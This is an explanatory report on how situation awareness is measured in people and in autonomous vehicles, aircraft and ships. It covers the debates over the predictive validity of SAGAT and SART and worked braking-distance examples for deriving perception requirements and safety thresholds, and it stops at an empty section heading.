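# Measuring situation awareness in autonomous systems to judge when they are no longer safe to operate

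## What situation awareness means for a machine

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car or an uncrewed aircraft or ship, that chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Its computer uses sensor data to build a picture of the surroundings, and the machine acts on that picture. When the picture becomes too inaccurate, the machine's actions are no longer safe. Human pilots face the same danger, and they call a good picture "situation awareness". Anyone who approves autonomous machines therefore needs a way to tell, from evidence that others can check, when a machine's situation awareness has become too poor for it to keep operating.

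Approval rules have mostly avoided this question by assuming a person at the controls. When naval officials clear an aircraft as safe to fly, they certify that it is safe in the hands of a qualified pilot, who remains responsible for it. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland dissertation, distinguishes clearing the aircraft, which is an engineering process, from qualifying the pilot, which is largely a matter of trust. A commanding officer vouches for the decisions the pilot will make when something unplanned happens. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to qualify, and according to the dissertation no method existed for certifying a vehicle to make those decisions instead.

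Road rules have the same gap. The UN rules on driver control assistance (published by EUR-Lex) cover systems that both steer and control speed, and they require the driver to supervise the system and the road. Only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for such systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They also cover vehicles with nobody ready to take over, according to a software vendor's summary (AUTOCRYPT, *The UN GTR for ADS*). One of the two texts that make up the rules, a draft UN Regulation, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

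The new rules still use a human driver as the standard. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a working paper for the UN guidance, describes a "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept. It leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply that concept, and it does not presume that any one approach is better. Directly measuring the car's situation awareness is therefore only one of several ways a manufacturer could satisfy an assessor.

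### Perception, comprehension and projection

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) describes her three-level model. Perception is picking up the relevant elements of the surroundings, comprehension is understanding what they mean, and projection is predicting what they will do in the near future. Endsley limits all three to a "volume of time and space", so awareness only has to cover what is close enough, in distance and in time, to matter.

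Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, 3 metres to the side of its path.

- **Perception.** The car's sensors register an object at that position, about the height of an adult, moving towards the road at 1.5 metres per second.
- **Comprehension.** The software classes the object as a pedestrian and the stripes on the road as a crossing. Together they mean that she is probably about to cross and that the car has to give way.
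- **Projection.** At her present speed she will enter the car's path in 2 seconds. The car will reach the same spot in 3 seconds, while she is still in the way.

Projection gives the car more time to react here. If the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 2 seconds, which is also when she steps into its path. A car that perceived her perfectly but reacted only once she was in the lane would have no margin left.

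Each level can fail while the one below it is sound. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* lists types of error in hospital incidents, and the list applies quite well to the car. Its perception errors include data that was unavailable, as when a parked van hides the pedestrian, and data that was misperceived. Its comprehension errors include using the wrong mental model and relying too much on default values; a car that assumed everyone at a kerb was waiting would make the second error. Its projection errors include over-projecting current trends, as when the car predicts that the pedestrian will keep walking in a straight line but she breaks into a run.

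Researchers who study language models use "situational awareness" in a different sense, to mean a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a model's knowledge of the context in which it operates, and calls a model's knowledge of its own identity and limits "self-awareness".

### What changes when the picture is data

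Pilots rarely notice the moment at which they lose situation awareness. According to a review by Nguyen and colleagues, the pilot's mental model begins to depart from reality, and the pilot fits later events into the faulty model until something happens that cannot be made to fit. The pilot then has to rebuild the whole picture in a hurry, if there is still time. The review lists loss of awareness as one of the main causes of accidents in which a crew flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, which killed more than 35,000 people between the 1920s and the end of the century. Student naval aviators learn to say that a student with good awareness is "ahead of the aircraft" and one without it is hanging on to the tail. Costello and Xu (2021), in *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, remark that pilots know their level of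 awareness exactly only when they realise they have none.

A machine differs in one helpful respect. Its picture sits in memory. In many driverless cars it takes the form of a list of tracked objects, each with a position, a speed, a class such as "pedestrian" and a time stamp. An engineer can record that list and lay it beside the ground truth, which means the actual state of the world at the same instant. Researchers who study pilots cannot do this and have to ask, with questionnaires or by freezing a simulator and putting questions. (Some cars pass camera images through a single neural network that produces steering commands directly. Their picture is stored data too, but it carries no labels, and getting a pedestrian's position out of it is a research problem in itself.)

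Nguyen and colleagues point out that models of individual awareness assume three things: that awareness is in the operator's head, that there is a ground truth to be known, and that some expert or normative standard defines good awareness. Replacing the pilot with a computer avoids the difficulty of looking into a head, because the computer's data can be read directly, but evaluators still need a ground truth and a standard. In a simulation, the ground truth is already available because the program that draws the pedestrian also holds her coordinates. On a test track, somebody has to measure it with separate instruments that are more accurate than the ones being tested. On a public road, there is usually nothing to compare with at the time, since a better source of information about the pedestrian would already be part of the car.

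A machine's picture of its surroundings can be wrong without any internal sign of the error. Costello and Xu describe a trial in which an optionally piloted UH-1 helicopter flew a resupply mission for the US Marine Corps, using satellite positioning, laser ranging and cameras to build its picture. On at least two occasions the safety pilot had to switch off the autonomous functions because the picture did not match reality. The first time, the helicopter was flying dangerously close to trees, and on a later flight it would have flown into them. The test team then made the helicopter wait before moving, which gave its processors longer to build the picture, and saw no further trouble with path planning.

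Costello and Xu take the episode as a hint that sensor quality and awareness are linked. Two incidents and one repair are weak evidence for that, and extra processing time is not the same as a better sensor. For approval, it matters more that the safety pilot noticed the problem both times, because a fully autonomous helicopter would not carry one. Human pilots are trained to check their understanding of the situation against other sources when they begin to doubt it. A machine does this only if its designers have built in the check, and Costello and Xu expect certification officials to hesitate until designers have done so.

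### Awareness, decision and outcome

Someone with an accurate picture of a situation can still make a bad decision, and even a good decision can have a bad result. In an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Endsley observed that people who make mistakes have often done the right thing for what they believed was happening, but "they have the wrong picture of what's going on". More rules about what to do would not have helped them, because their error was in understanding the situation.

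A car can have good or poor situation awareness whether or not an accident follows. It may fail to detect a pedestrian but pass her safely because she stops at the kerb to answer her phone. It may track her correctly and brake in good time, only for a lorry with failed brakes to hit it from behind. It may also track her to the centimetre and still drive on because its planning software accepts too small a gap, in which case better sensors would not help.

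Results are therefore a poor guide to awareness. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an experienced human operator may perform satisfactorily with inadequate awareness, while a novice who understands the situation better performs worse. A clean driving record is similarly ambiguous because it depends on the quality of decisions and the behaviour of other road users as well as on awareness.

Evidence from collisions is also slow to accumulate. Suppose a car misses one in every 1,000 pedestrians near a kerb, and one in 50 of the missed pedestrians then walks into its path. The car will hit somebody about once in 50,000 encounters. A tester who compares the car's picture of its surroundings with ground truth will find the fault roughly 50 times as often as one who waits for collisions.

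Counting errors is a poor way to measure awareness because most errors are harmless. A one-metre error in the position of someone 150 metres away on the far pavement changes no decision, but the same error about a person at the edge of the car's lane could kill her. Errors should therefore be weighed by their effect on the decision that depends on them. An awareness requirement provides a basis for this by specifying one item the system must know for a given decision, how accurately it must know it, and by when. For the car at the crossing, one requirement might be to know the pedestrian's position to within half a metre at least 2 seconds before she reaches the car's path.

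### From opinion to measurement

A subjective measure of awareness relies on somebody's opinion, such as a pilot's rating of how well she understood the flight or an instructor's rating of her from the next seat. An objective measure compares something observable with a stated reference, using a procedure that would give another tester the same answer. Self-ratings are flawed because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, people with poor awareness may not know that their awareness is poor. A machine's confidence score deserves some of the same suspicion, even though it is a number, because the software that misread the scene may also have produced the score. The score becomes evidence only after somebody has checked it against ground truth.

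Perla and colleagues at CNA, an American research organisation, concluded in 2000 that there was no generally accepted objective way to measure situational awareness in individuals or groups. But they thought estimates tied to a specific situation were possible, and most later work on machines is similarly tied to specific situations.

Costello and Xu describe their aim as an "objective measure" for a "subjective end". Engineers design an aircraft to objective measures, such as holding a set speed at a set altitude. Certification also covers abilities that no single figure captures, such as fitting in with equipment already in service, and designers struggle to build towards these goals unless somebody translates them into figures. Aviation has done this before for aircraft handling. In the 1920s and 1930s designers doubted that anyone could write a black-and-white standard for good handling,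 but by the 1940s the first specifications existed, with requirements such as an upper limit on how steeply the force on the control stick could change. Test pilots later gained the Cooper–Harper scale, which leads them through a series of fairly unambiguous choices to a rating from 1 to 10, and a US military specification ties such ratings to measurable properties of the aircraft.

The precedent is encouraging up to a point. A test pilot can fly an aircraft and report whether it handles well, so engineers could check their figures against the pilot's opinion. Nobody experiences a machine's picture of its situation, so nobody can give a similar report on it. Costello and Xu worsened the sensors of a simulated drone until its picture was no longer good enough. Their measurement was objective, but they had to ask four senior naval officers to judge how large an error was tolerable.

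Such a measurement could govern a machine in use through an indicator, a threshold and a trigger. An indicator is a measurable quantity that represents how adequate the system's situation awareness is. For the car, it could be the distance between where its software places pedestrians and where they really are. The real positions are unknown in traffic, so the indicator there could instead be the disagreement between the car's camera and its laser scanner. A threshold is the value of the indicator beyond which awareness counts as inadequate, such as half a metre. A trigger links a crossed threshold to a specified action, such as slowing to walking pace if the disagreement exceeds half a metre for one second. The indicator affects safety only through the threshold and the trigger, either of which can be badly chosen even when the measurement is excellent.

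Thresholds are valid only for stated conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions (place, weather, speed, traffic) for which its makers designed it and the authorities approved it. The draft UN guidance that GlobalAutoRegs lists defines the term similarly. Leaving the domain is different from losing awareness. A car can leave its approved area while still perceiving the road perfectly, and mud on a sensor can stop it from perceiving the road while it is well inside that area.

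A fallback is what the system does when it can no longer carry out its task safely. For a road vehicle it usually ends in a stop, a stable end state called the mitigated risk condition, or "minimal risk condition" in older texts. In January 2020 BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, described a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June the entry described a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. An inspector can check whether a car has stopped much more easily than whether it has minimised the likelihood of a collision. The UN drafters also expect a full stop with the parking brake on, according to a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, but they leave the place open. Their examples range from stopping in the lane to driving on to the nearest parking spot. The car needs a usable picture of the road to reach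 any of these places, and a much fuller one to reach a parking spot than to stop in its lane.

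## How it is measured in people, and whether a safe level can be set

A threshold for awareness is useful only if there is a score to compare with it, and researchers have spent about four decades devising ways to score awareness in people. In *When is more actually better?*, a paper on drivers published online in November 2024, De Zwart, Jansen and colleagues sort these methods into four groups. Testers can ask people to rate their own awareness, question them about the facts of the situation, record how they take in information, or infer their awareness from how well they perform.

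### Ratings, questions, gaze and performance

The most popular self-rating is the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART). After a flight, the pilot rates how well she understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention she had available. The score is her understanding minus the excess of demand over supply:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose she rates her understanding at 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, the demand at 6 and the supply at 4. Her score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. On a quieter flight her understanding is the same but the demand is only 3, so her score doubles to 5 − (3 − 4) = 6. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports a frequent criticism along these lines, that SART largely measures mental workload.

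Self-ratings are cheap and do not interrupt the task. According to Green and colleagues, the US military mostly uses them to measure awareness in its final tests before a system enters service. In 2020 Endsley published a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled many studies, to compare self-ratings with scores from factual questions. Most of the studies found no significant correlation between SART, a self-rating scale, and the factual scores. De Zwart and colleagues add that self-ratings are more closely related to people's confidence in what they know.

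Endsley's own method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), tests operators in a simulator. At a random moment, the tester freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks factual questions that the operator must answer from memory.

Suppose a driver in a simulator approaches the pedestrian crossing, with the pedestrian again 30 metres ahead. The tester blanks the screen and asks how far ahead the nearest pedestrian is. The driver answers 38 metres. The simulator has stored the true distance, so the tester can calculate the error, which is 8 metres. If the tester decided beforehand to accept errors of up to 5 metres, the answer scores 0. With a tolerance of 10 metres, it would score 1. If 14 out of 20 drivers answer correctly, the group scores 70% on this item. Another question could test projection by asking whether the pedestrian will be in the car's lane when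 the car reaches her. Each item gets its own score, and any tolerance used in the scoring has to be justified.

Nguyen and colleagues raise the concern that a freeze may test memory instead of awareness, because people may use information they cannot recall a moment later. De Zwart and colleagues cite a study of train operators who scored remarkably low on perception but better on comprehension and projection, which suggests that they had taken in details they could not report.

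The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) poses questions without freezing the task. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when there is time. The score is how long the operator takes to answer correctly. An air traffic controller who already knows which of two aircraft is lower should answer faster than one who has to search the display. However, a question may draw the controller's attention to an aircraft they had missed, which changes the awareness the test is supposed to measure.

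Gaze tracking doesn't interrupt people, but it shows only where they looked. People can look at something without taking it in, a problem that Nguyen and colleagues call "look but do not see". Researchers are also trying brain signals. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain's electrical activity in 29 people and used near-infrared light to measure brain activity in 24; 18 people were in both groups. They wanted an alternative to SAGAT because its freezes limit its use outside simulators. Green and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands how physiological signals relate to mental states.

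Performance measures, such as targets hit or reaction time to a hazard, are the most indirect because they mix awareness with skill and luck. Asking operators questions about the situation can reveal poor awareness earlier. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators understood the situation less well when monitoring a fully automated system than when working with partial automation or none, and so were poorly prepared to step in.

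### How well the scores predict performance

If awareness matters for safety, people with higher scores should usually perform better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) pooled studies from aviation, driving, the military and other fields, and found a mean correlation with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for, which for SAGAT is about a fifth (0.46² ≈ 0.21). The rest comes from other sources, including measurement error.

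Even a fifth may be an overestimate. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. They re-examined 38 of the papers, which reported 241 correlations, and calculated that her filter would remove 124 of them. The median study had 24 participants. In a study of that size, a correlation must reach roughly 0.27 to count as even nearly significant, so weaker results could not lower the average. When they included all 241 correlations, the mean fell to 0.29.

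Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant. The median paper reported three. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that a paper with three correlations and 24 participants has a 79% chance of full marks even if the true correlation is only 0.29.

Their own figure of 0.29 has weaknesses too. They reused Endsley's selection of papers instead of searching the literature, and 14 of those papers omitted details of 139 correlations that the researchers had evidently tested. The missing results were probably weak, so 0.29 may still be too high. A later meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) searched the literature systematically and found 0.26.

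| Analysis | Correlations included | Mean correlation | Share of variation in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley, SAGAT only | Significant or nearly so | 0.46 | 21% |
| Endsley, SPAM only | Significant or nearly so | 0.41 | 17% |
| Bakdash and colleagues, three measures | All 241 reported in 38 papers | 0.29 | 8% |
| Bakdash, ten measures | 678 from 77 papers | 0.26 | 7% |

Individual correlations vary widely around these averages. In the largest analysis, they could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better scores may perform no better. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies, also reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance.

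Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, reply that the critics ignored the logical links between particular aspects of awareness and particular aspects of performance. This is reasonable, since a driver's knowledge of the route should help her navigate, but there is no reason to expect it to prevent collisions. However, researchers have to decide which links are relevant before they see the results. If they treat a correlation as relevant because it turned out to be significant, the average is bound to overstate how well awareness predicts performance. Endsley and Sasangohar also cite Endsley's finding that objective measures predicted performance in 89% of studies. But according to Bakdash and colleagues, she counted a study as a success based on its best result. If so, the 89% figure does not answer the criticism.

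### Whether any score is safe

Suppose drivers score 60% on a set of awareness questions with an old dashboard and 75% with a new one. De Zwart and colleagues distinguish four ways to interpret such a result. Most studies use only a relative interpretation, which is that drivers were more aware with the new dashboard. A reference scale would rate 75% as, for example, "fair" or "good". A safety criterion would classify it as safe or unsafe. A context-dependent criterion would vary the safety threshold with the situation, so 75% might be enough on an empty motorway but far too low outside a school.

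The researchers interviewed five experts about these possibilities in October 2023. The sample is small and far from neutral, since the researchers preferred people who knew SAGAT and all five became co-authors of the paper. Even so, the experts disagreed about whether anyone could set a safe level.

Endsley rejected any criterion below full awareness. Awareness makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so she argued that any threshold under 100% would allow for accidents and that the goal should be to maximise awareness. Cheryl Bolstad, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, thought a threshold was possible in theory but very hard to set. She could say that drivers who scored above average over ten tests were probably safer than those who scored below it, but not where "poor" ended and "good" began. She also said she had never seen a participant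 with a perfect score.

Her remark is a problem for Endsley's position. If only full awareness is safe, none of Bolstad's participants was safe to drive, and a licensing authority applying that rule would have to refuse them all. Endsley's advice makes sense for a designer, who can always try to improve a display. But an authority has to accept or refuse each driver, and whenever it accepts one, it in effect tolerates some lack of awareness.

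Joost de Winter of Delft University of Technology suggested using accident records to place drivers on a scale. Researchers would show many drivers a large set of traffic scenes, compare their answers with their recorded accidents, and keep the scenes that best separated safer drivers from less safe ones. A ball rolling into the road would probably be a poor test item because nearly everyone notices it, but a subtle cue might work well. De Winter expected such a test to predict accidents only weakly. The test would rank drivers by safety without showing how much safer one was than another.

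De Zwart and colleagues outline how a safe level of awareness could be set. In their method, society first decides how much risk on the road it will accept, which they regard as a political question. Researchers then use the measured relationship between awareness and safety to find the awareness score that corresponds to that risk. Because the relationship is uncertain, the calculation gives two thresholds. Scores below the lower one are classed as unsafe, scores above the upper one are classed as safe, and scores in between are left unclassified. A cautious authority could treat those in between as unsafe.

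At present the middle zone would take up most of the scale, because knowing a person's awareness score narrows the range of their likely performance very little. If the relationship is linear, people with the same score would still vary in performance 89% as much as people in general at a correlation of 0.46, and 97% as much at a correlation of 0.26. De Zwart and colleagues hope to shrink the zone by accounting for other influences, such as reaction time.

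Part of the problem may be that testers add up answers of unequal importance. Mark Young of the University of Southampton asked whether a driver who answers 7 questions out of 10 correctly is "70% aware". A driver can know 90% of the facts and still be in great danger if they miss the car on a collision course, while someone who knows little except that car's path may avoid the crash. De Zwart and colleagues therefore want to weight each item by its importance for safety, using only what a driver could have known at the time. Testers who chose the weights afterwards would always treat the car that happened to swerve as the important one.

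The weights would also have to change with the situation. De Zwart and colleagues cite a study of three driver displays in which the display that worked best in hazardous scenes, such as complex roads, worked worst in critical scenes, where the driver had to intervene.

### "Loss of awareness" as an explanation

Some critics doubt that situation awareness explains accidents. The psychologist John Flach warned in the 1990s that the argument can be circular. If a crew flies a working aircraft into a hillside, an investigator may conclude that they lost situation awareness and cite the crash itself as evidence. This renames the accident without showing what the crew failed to see or why. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a similar objection in a 2004 paper, which called such concepts "folk models" and argued that no evidence could prove them wrong. Young said in his interview that it is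 easy to say a driver in a crash lost awareness, but that this does not help the investigator.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to a critique of situation awareness in 2008, arguing that many experiments support the concept and that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance. Endsley and Sasangohar believe this reply "thoroughly debunked" the critique. In *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2015) defends the concept as useful and again distinguishes awareness from decision and action.

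The separation breaks the circle, provided that awareness is measured before the outcome is known. A tester might freeze a simulator mid-flight and find that the pilot has misjudged her altitude by 300 metres. The pilot may still land safely, so a prediction based on her score can be wrong. An accident investigator who has only the wreckage cannot compare a prediction with an outcome in this way, so Flach's objection still applies to a verdict of "lost awareness". It also applies to a meta-analysis that discards unfavourable correlations, because discarding them nearly guarantees its conclusion.

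*Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), a commentary on Endsley's model, objects to treating the mind and the situation as two separate systems, and contrasts this with a view of the mind as a means of adapting to what the situation demands. On that view, evaluators should ask whether a person's picture of the situation is adequate for the task, because a picture that matches the world in every detail is not necessarily a good one. An awareness requirement partly meets this objection, because it specifies only what a particular decision needs.

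### What carries over to machines

Scoring each item separately also suits autonomous systems. Endsley warned in her interview that a single total hides trade-offs, because a display projected onto the windscreen, for example, may make drivers more aware of their speed but less aware of something else. A software update could create a similar trade-off in a driverless car. If the car's detection rate rises from 90% to 96% for pedestrians and falls from 90% to 84% for cyclists, the average of the two rates remains 90%, and an assessor who saw only that average would miss the serious decline in detecting cyclists.

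Testers can also use questions with checkable answers to assess machines, and they still need to set tolerances in advance. If a car keeps a list of the objects it is tracking, testers can take the answers from that list. Green and colleagues propose something similar for soldiers. Commanders already tell their units which facts to report, so testers could calculate what percentage of the known facts a unit reported, how many of the reports were correct and how long they took to arrive. Nobody has yet validated the method for people, but its advantage is that testers never have to stop the task. They can calculate the same three figures from a machine's log.

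An engineer does not need to freeze the task for such a machine, because they can copy its object list many times a second while it drives. Copying the list does not rely on memory or alert the car to a pedestrian it had missed, so the main objections to SAGAT and SPAM do not apply.

Self-ratings cannot measure a machine's awareness. Even in people they mostly reflect confidence, and a machine has no experience of understanding or effort to report. Correlations between people's answers and their performance, often from groups of about 24, do not apply to a car either, because it may depend more or less heavily on its model of the scene than a driver does. Engineers can measure that dependence directly by replaying one scene thousands of times, adding a known error to the car's model each time and noting when its decision becomes unsafe. Experimenters cannot do this with a human driver, who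 would remember the scene.

De Winter's plan to calibrate a test against accident records relies on differences between drivers, so it would need changing for autonomous cars. A thousand cars with the same sensors and software are almost equivalent to a single driver. Their accident records could help to compare software versions or identify dangerous kinds of scene, but not to distinguish safer individual cars from less safe ones.

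## Listing what the system must know and estimating the chance that it does not

Testers need a list of what a system must know before they can test its awareness, and tests based on that list will not reveal what it leaves out. For example, if the list for an autonomous ship omits the strength of the current, the ship can pass every test and still drift into the quay.

### From goals to items of information

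Analysts usually list what a human operator must know by using goal-directed task analysis. They identify the operator's goals, then the decisions each goal involves, then the information each decision needs, as Endsley explains in *Determining SA Requirements*.

*Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) applies the method to one manoeuvre at one wharf in Trois-Rivières, Canada. The wharf is at right angles to the Saint Lawrence River, so a ship must turn 90 degrees to enter the dock, and it can take up to 30 minutes to stop. The researchers interviewed eight pilots for one to two hours each, showed them a video of the docking, and had them correct a draft of the analysis. The final analysis has 8 main goals, 50 sub-goals and decisions, and 116 items of information: 80 to perceive, 26 to comprehend and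 10 to project.

One branch starts from the goal of turning the ship in the basin. The pilot must perceive the current, wind, engine power, and the ship's position and speed. The pilot must comprehend how far wind and current will push the ship off its line, and how much its speed differs from the speed the turn needs. The pilot must then project where the ship will be when it turns and how fast it will swing.

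The pilots used two different docking strategies when coming downstream, but their goals and information needs were similar, which suggests that the list reflects the task and not just one person's habits. However, a computer could not use the list as published. Some of the entries under perception, such as "visual exploration" and the electronic chart, are sources of information rather than facts the system must know. Several entries under comprehension take values such as "unfavourable, neutral, favourable" without numerical definitions, and none of the published entries has a deadline.

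The pilots also worked from memory. Haffaci and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots may therefore have missed knowledge they use but cannot put into words. A human trainee can pick up such knowledge by watching, but a machine's designers may leave it out.

Engineers can also derive requirements from a hazard analysis, as *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes. They go through the situations in the car's operational design domain and ask what crash could follow if the car misperceived something. They then specify which types of fact the car must perceive, from what distance, how quickly and with how much uncertainty. For example, the car must perceive a big pothole for safety, but slight roughness matters only for comfort.

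Each item also needs a definition. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. Someone wheeling a bicycle fits this definition, but someone sitting on the bicycle and pushing along with one foot is harder to classify. They suggest measuring such vagueness by how often people labeling training images disagree.

Each method can find requirements that the other misses. An experienced pilot is unlikely to mention that her eyes must be working, whereas a hazard analysis of a driverless car should soon identify the need for working cameras. But the pilots in Trois-Rivières knew about local manoeuvres that an engineer in an office might never think of.

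### From a braking distance to a deadline

The accuracy and the deadline in an awareness requirement come from the decision that depends on the item. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a pedestrian in its lane. The car takes 0.5 seconds to start braking after it has located her and then slows at 4 metres per second squared. It covers some distance during the delay and some while braking:

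stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

= 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 7 + 24 = 31 metres

The car must therefore locate her before she is 31 metres away. Its estimate of her position will be slightly wrong, which is dangerous if it places her too far away. If the estimate can be off by half a metre, the car has to brake as if she were that much closer, which increases the required distance to about 31.6 metres. The requirement is then to know the position of any pedestrian in the car's path to within 0.5 metres by the time the pedestrian is 31.6 metres away, or about 2.3 seconds' travel.

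Each input is an assumption that an assessor can challenge. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) allows one second for reaction, because classifying and tracking a new road user may take up to 0.4 seconds and the brakes then need time to respond. With that delay the car needs 38 metres, plus a gap to stop in. *The missing link* (2021), a study of how a car detects a stopped vehicle ahead, assumes a gap of 4 metres, which would make the total 42 metres.

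If the car can't meet the deadline because something blocks its view, it has to slow down until the deadline falls within the distance it can see. With 10 metres of clear view and the original half-second delay, the formula gives a maximum speed of about 26 km/h. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* works through a harder case, in which a car passes a large parked vehicle with 1 metre to spare and a pedestrian might step out from behind it at 1.6 metres per second. The car has to start slowing about 20 metres before it reaches the parked vehicle, and for a short stretch it must drive at under 1 metre per second. Few human drivers do that, because they assume that nobody will step out. A designer who wants the car to keep up with traffic has to make the same assumption and write it down.

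Published examples show how easily the justification for such figures can be lost. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from the rule that the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives three requirements for the car's detection software. The software must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away, place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, and miss them in no more than 1 video frame in 5.

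The paper justifies the 50 metres by assuming that a car braking comfortably on a damp road loses 20 km/h every second, and so needs around 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. But at that rate the car stops in 3 seconds at an average of 30 km/h, which takes only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would cover a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, but the paper does not mention one. The discrepancy is on the safe side, though an assessor could not tell how much margin the designers intended.

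*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, adapts these requirements and keeps the 50-centimetre figure. It also requires 93% accuracy within 80 metres, a threshold taken from a worked example in a guidance document. The developers confirmed the threshold in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but such tests can only show that the system reaches 93%, not whether that is accurate enough.

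An average also doesn't show whether misses are scattered or consecutive, so a useful requirement limits the longest run of misses as well as the average rate. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* allows its system to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. According to *The missing link*, a car that is braking for a stopped vehicle can tolerate scattered misses, because its tracking software remembers an object through several missed frames. The danger begins after 14 missed frames in a row, or 1.4 seconds at 10 frames per second. If each frame had an independent 7% chance of a miss, this would practically never happen. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame will probably hide her in the next.

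Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works in the other direction, from a tolerable number of failures to a requirement for each frame. In his example, a car must recognise stop signs, and safety analysts first decide how many it may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that limit by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. If the limit were 1 miss and the car passed 500 signs, that chance would be 1 in 500. The system's architect then works out how many frames must show the sign for the car to respond safely.

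Hawkins concludes that the system must detect signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place them within 1.2 metres, but he does not show how he calculated the 95%. The position limit can be looser than the 50 centimetres for pedestrians because an error in a sign's position matters mainly when it makes the car apply the sign to the wrong road.

### Weights that change with the scene

A list of requirements does not rank failures by importance, which changes from second to second. For example, the same car at 50 km/h might locate the pedestrian on time or half a second late.

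| Distance to the pedestrian | Braking needed if the car locates her now | Braking needed if it locates her 0.5 s later |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.8 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| 31 m | 4.0 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² |
| 20 m | 7.4 m/s² | 15.8 m/s² |

At 60 metres the lapse makes almost no difference. At 31 metres it turns a comfortable stop into a hard one. At 20 metres it makes a collision unavoidable, because stopping in time would require braking at 15.8 metres per second squared, which ordinary tyres cannot achieve even on a dry road.

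*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) weights errors in a similar way. It weights an object the car misses by the peak braking that the miss makes necessary, and an object the car falsely detects by the total speed the car loses by reacting to it. Both are physical quantities, which makes them easier to check than an expert's ranking. Earlier measures compare the route the car plans with and without the error, which, according to the paper, does not give an interpretable physical quantity for each error.

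Weights also depend on what the car might do next. In her interview with de Zwart and colleagues, Endsley described a vehicle swerving in front of a driver. To avoid it by steering left, the driver must know what is in the left lane. She doesn't need to know this if she brakes, but the vehicles behind her then matter more. Drivers don't know in advance which reaction they will need, so Endsley recommended keeping track of every vehicle nearby. A driverless car whose software compares several manoeuvres must do the same, because it needs the information before it can reject any of them.

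De Zwart and colleagues collected several ways to set the weights. Experienced drivers could rank the items, although they cannot always explain their choices. Researchers could count how often these drivers look at each item, search crash records for common causes, or calculate the time left before a collision. They could also exclude anything that cannot affect the driver, such as traffic beyond a physical barrier. De Zwart and colleagues suggest applying several methods to the same scenes and checking whether the rankings agree. They also warn against attending only to what matters at the moment, since an unimportant item can suddenly become critical. A designer could therefore give every item a low minimum weight and raise it as the danger grows.

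*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) defines an object's relevance as its impact on the autonomous vehicle's driving. This suits an engineer who wants to explain why a car braked, but it would be circular for an assessor to judge the car this way, because a cyclist whom the car ignores has no impact on its driving and would count as irrelevant. The paper also cites work that defines an object as relevant if missing it could endanger safety, which is better suited to deciding whether to approve a system.

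*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) combines an object's speed, direction, distance, size and potential for damage into a single safety score. Weighting by these factors is sensible, but an assessor would still need a separate score for each class of object, because a single total hides trade-offs.

### Who knows each item

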